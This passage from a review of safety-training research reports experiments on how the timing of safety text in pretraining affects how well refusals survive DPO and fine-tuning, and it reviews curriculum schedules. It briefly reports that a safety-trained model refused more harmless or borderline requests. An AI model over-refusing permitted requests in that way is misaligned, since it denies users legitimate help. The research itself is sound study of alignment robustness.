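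The safety version trained on harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Each of the other five trained on ordinary web text, web text from a different filter, writing about how AI should behave, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. All six then received the same training on example answers, including refusals, followed by the same DPO training on pairs of answers rated for general quality.

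Before DPO, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%. DPO then made both refuse less often, a side effect of training that didn't target safety. Lu and colleagues measured the loss:

refusal lost = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO

| Test of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
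| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The two models showed no sign of this difference before DPO. The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both versions learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version.

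The writing about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model is probably not just memorising phrases such as "I cannot help with that". The synthetic educational text protected refusals on some tests, but it is unclear why.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of about 21 points in the model trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 points in the model trained on it first. Both models were trained on the same text in the same amounts, a control that Sam and colleagues' experiment lacks.

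The safety collection contained only 219 million tokens, so the researchers had repeated it about 2.3 times to fill the final stretch. To check whether repetition caused the protection, they trained another version on a single pass. It kept most of the benefit:

| Test | Web text | Safety text, 2.3 passes | Safety text, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
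| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

The numbers are again points of refusal lost, from a separate set of runs.

The effect was smaller in models that had already trained for longer. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved an average of 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. If the effect depends on the safety text's share of all training, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the 9.1-point result. That is a large part of a typical mid-training stage and far more safety text than the researchers had.

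The safety version also refused more harmless or borderline requests and scored 0.9 points lower on average across four general tests. It clearly kept more of its refusals, but its answers may not have been much less harmful, since a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two models. In a repeat with a Pythia model, the safety version's refusals again fell less (by 10.5 points, compared with 25.3), and this time it was no more likely to refuse borderline requests.

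These results are consistent with those of Sam and colleagues, whose best models were also trained on safety material at the end. Tice and colleagues likewise found that stories about AI changed base models most when they came late in training.

### Explanations and what they predict

Sam and colleagues compare their schedule to human education, in which people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. They suggest that a model's safety may be more durable if it first absorbs general knowledge from safe text. If so, starting at 20% should work better than starting at 0%, even when both models read the same amount of harmful or rewritten material. The best starting point should also depend on what the model has already learned, so it should come earlier if the initial text is richer.

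One suggested explanation for the SafeBeam results is that an early start helps the model learn the connection between the marker and harmful text. If so, results should get steadily worse as the start moves later, and a late start with more densely marked text could match an early one. Most of the SafeBeam results fit the first prediction, but those under GCG attacks do not. No one has tested the second prediction.

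Another explanation is that later training may overwrite less of what a model first saw during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed supply of text about music, in different proportions, between small models' pretraining and a later specialised stage, then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that saw all the music text in the specialised stage predicted such text best immediately afterwards. After the chemistry training, however, models that had seen some of it during pretraining did better.

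Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and never learns those below a certain strength. Mixing a little specialised text into pretraining gives its patterns some strength:

strength in the mixture = share of specialised text × strength in the specialised text

Suppose a pattern has a strength of 20 in the music text and the network needs a strength of 0.1 to learn it. Music then has to make up only 0.5% of the mixture. A network that never learns the pattern in pretraining can't acquire it later and has to adapt patterns it also uses for other subjects. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared patterns, whereas it would have left a separate music pattern unchanged.

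This predicts that early exposure may make no visible difference until someone trains the model further, which fits the large effect of mathematics training in Sam and colleagues' experiment. It also predicts that some of the benefit should last after the early text stops. Lu and colleagues' order test seems to contradict this, because the safety text lost its effect when web text followed it. But their "first" safety text came after 49 billion tokens of other training, so it was hardly early in Feng and colleagues' sense. Feng and colleagues' own experiments used music, chemistry and general instructions, not harmful text.

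The best time to add specialised text may also depend on how much of it there is. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on specialised text. A collection of 300 million specialised tokens helped most when they mixed it into pretraining from the start, but a collection of 30 million worked better when they added it only in the last 20 billion tokens. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model memorises text it has seen too often and gets worse at predicting similar text.

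At 1% of the mixture, the smaller collection would repeat about 67 times over the full run but only about seven times in the last tenth. However, a mixture of 0.1% throughout the run would also repeat it about seven times, and the late mixture did better than that too, so repetition can't be the whole reason. If repetition is part of the reason, developers should introduce plentiful safety text early and save a small, valuable collection for later.

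The mechanism is still unknown, but the simplest explanation is that models partly forget earlier text as they train on later text. If so, the last material should have the most influence, as it did in Lu and colleagues' order test. But forgetting doesn't explain why the safety version looked the same as the others until DPO began. Lu and colleagues checked whether DPO had changed that version less, but it moved the parameters by almost the same amount in the safety and web versions. They also found no clear difference along a direction in the activations associated with refusal.

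An experiment could distinguish between several of these explanations by training three models on the same safety text, with one seeing it early in training, one late, and one throughout. All three would then get identical fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. The early model should keep the most protection if separate patterns matter most, while the late model should keep the most if forgetting matters most.

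### Why a switch is not a gradual increase

Sam and colleagues call their schedules "safety curricula", but each one changes the mixture at most once. A gradual schedule would raise the share of harmful material in several steps or continuously. The invented schedules below contain the same total amount of harmful material, and each column shows its share of the text in one fifth of training.

| Schedule | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
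|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Switch at 20% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradual increase | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The experiment by Sam and colleagues resembles the first two rows, except that its totals are not equal. It provides no evidence about the third row. A model might benefit from seeing small amounts of harmful text early in training, or it might need only a period of safe text followed by the full mixture.

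Even a direct comparison of these schedules could mislead, because the gradual one ends with the most harmful text. If it produced the safest model, the cause could be the final 8% rather than the slow increase before it. Researchers could reduce this problem by ending every run with the same mixture, used long enough to even out the effect of the last text.

"Gradual" could also refer to severity. A developer might keep harmful text at 4% throughout but start with mild insults and move on to threats and detailed criminal advice. That would be a different experiment and would require a reliable way to rank harms.

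The closest pretraining studies test neither kind of increase. Li and colleagues raised the share of 4chan text from one model to the next, but not within a run. Wang and colleagues added toxic Reddit posts near the end of pretraining but did not compare different times to start adding them.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose something closer to gradual exposure. Their model would first read simple definitions of honesty, then historical examples of corruption and its consequences, and later complex ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They argue that this would let values develop along with abilities, but they ran no experiment. *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open how to check which values the model has learned. The proposed order runs mainly from simple to complex, so the model would read about corruption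 before the dilemmas, many of which may involve less wrongdoing.

A gradual schedule has worked in post-training, with a different meaning of "hard". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, all with their original safeguards removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They ranked the pairs by comparing each with the answer that the model gave before training:

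margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A pair's margin is the similarity of the model's own answer to the safe answer minus its similarity to the unsafe one. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a margin of 0.3, which counts as fairly easy, while 0.4 and 0.7 give −0.3, which counts as hard. Training had three stages of increasing difficulty, and within each stage the pool of available pairs grew quickly at first and then more slowly. A pool that started almost empty would contain half of the stage's pairs after a quarter of the steps.

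On average, this schedule lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak by 16.5 points, compared with ordinary DPO on the same data. The models still answered nearly all harmless requests. But the hardest pairs were not necessarily the most harmful. A request for bomb-making instructions would count as easy if the model already tended to refuse it, while a request for a mildly insulting joke could count as hard.
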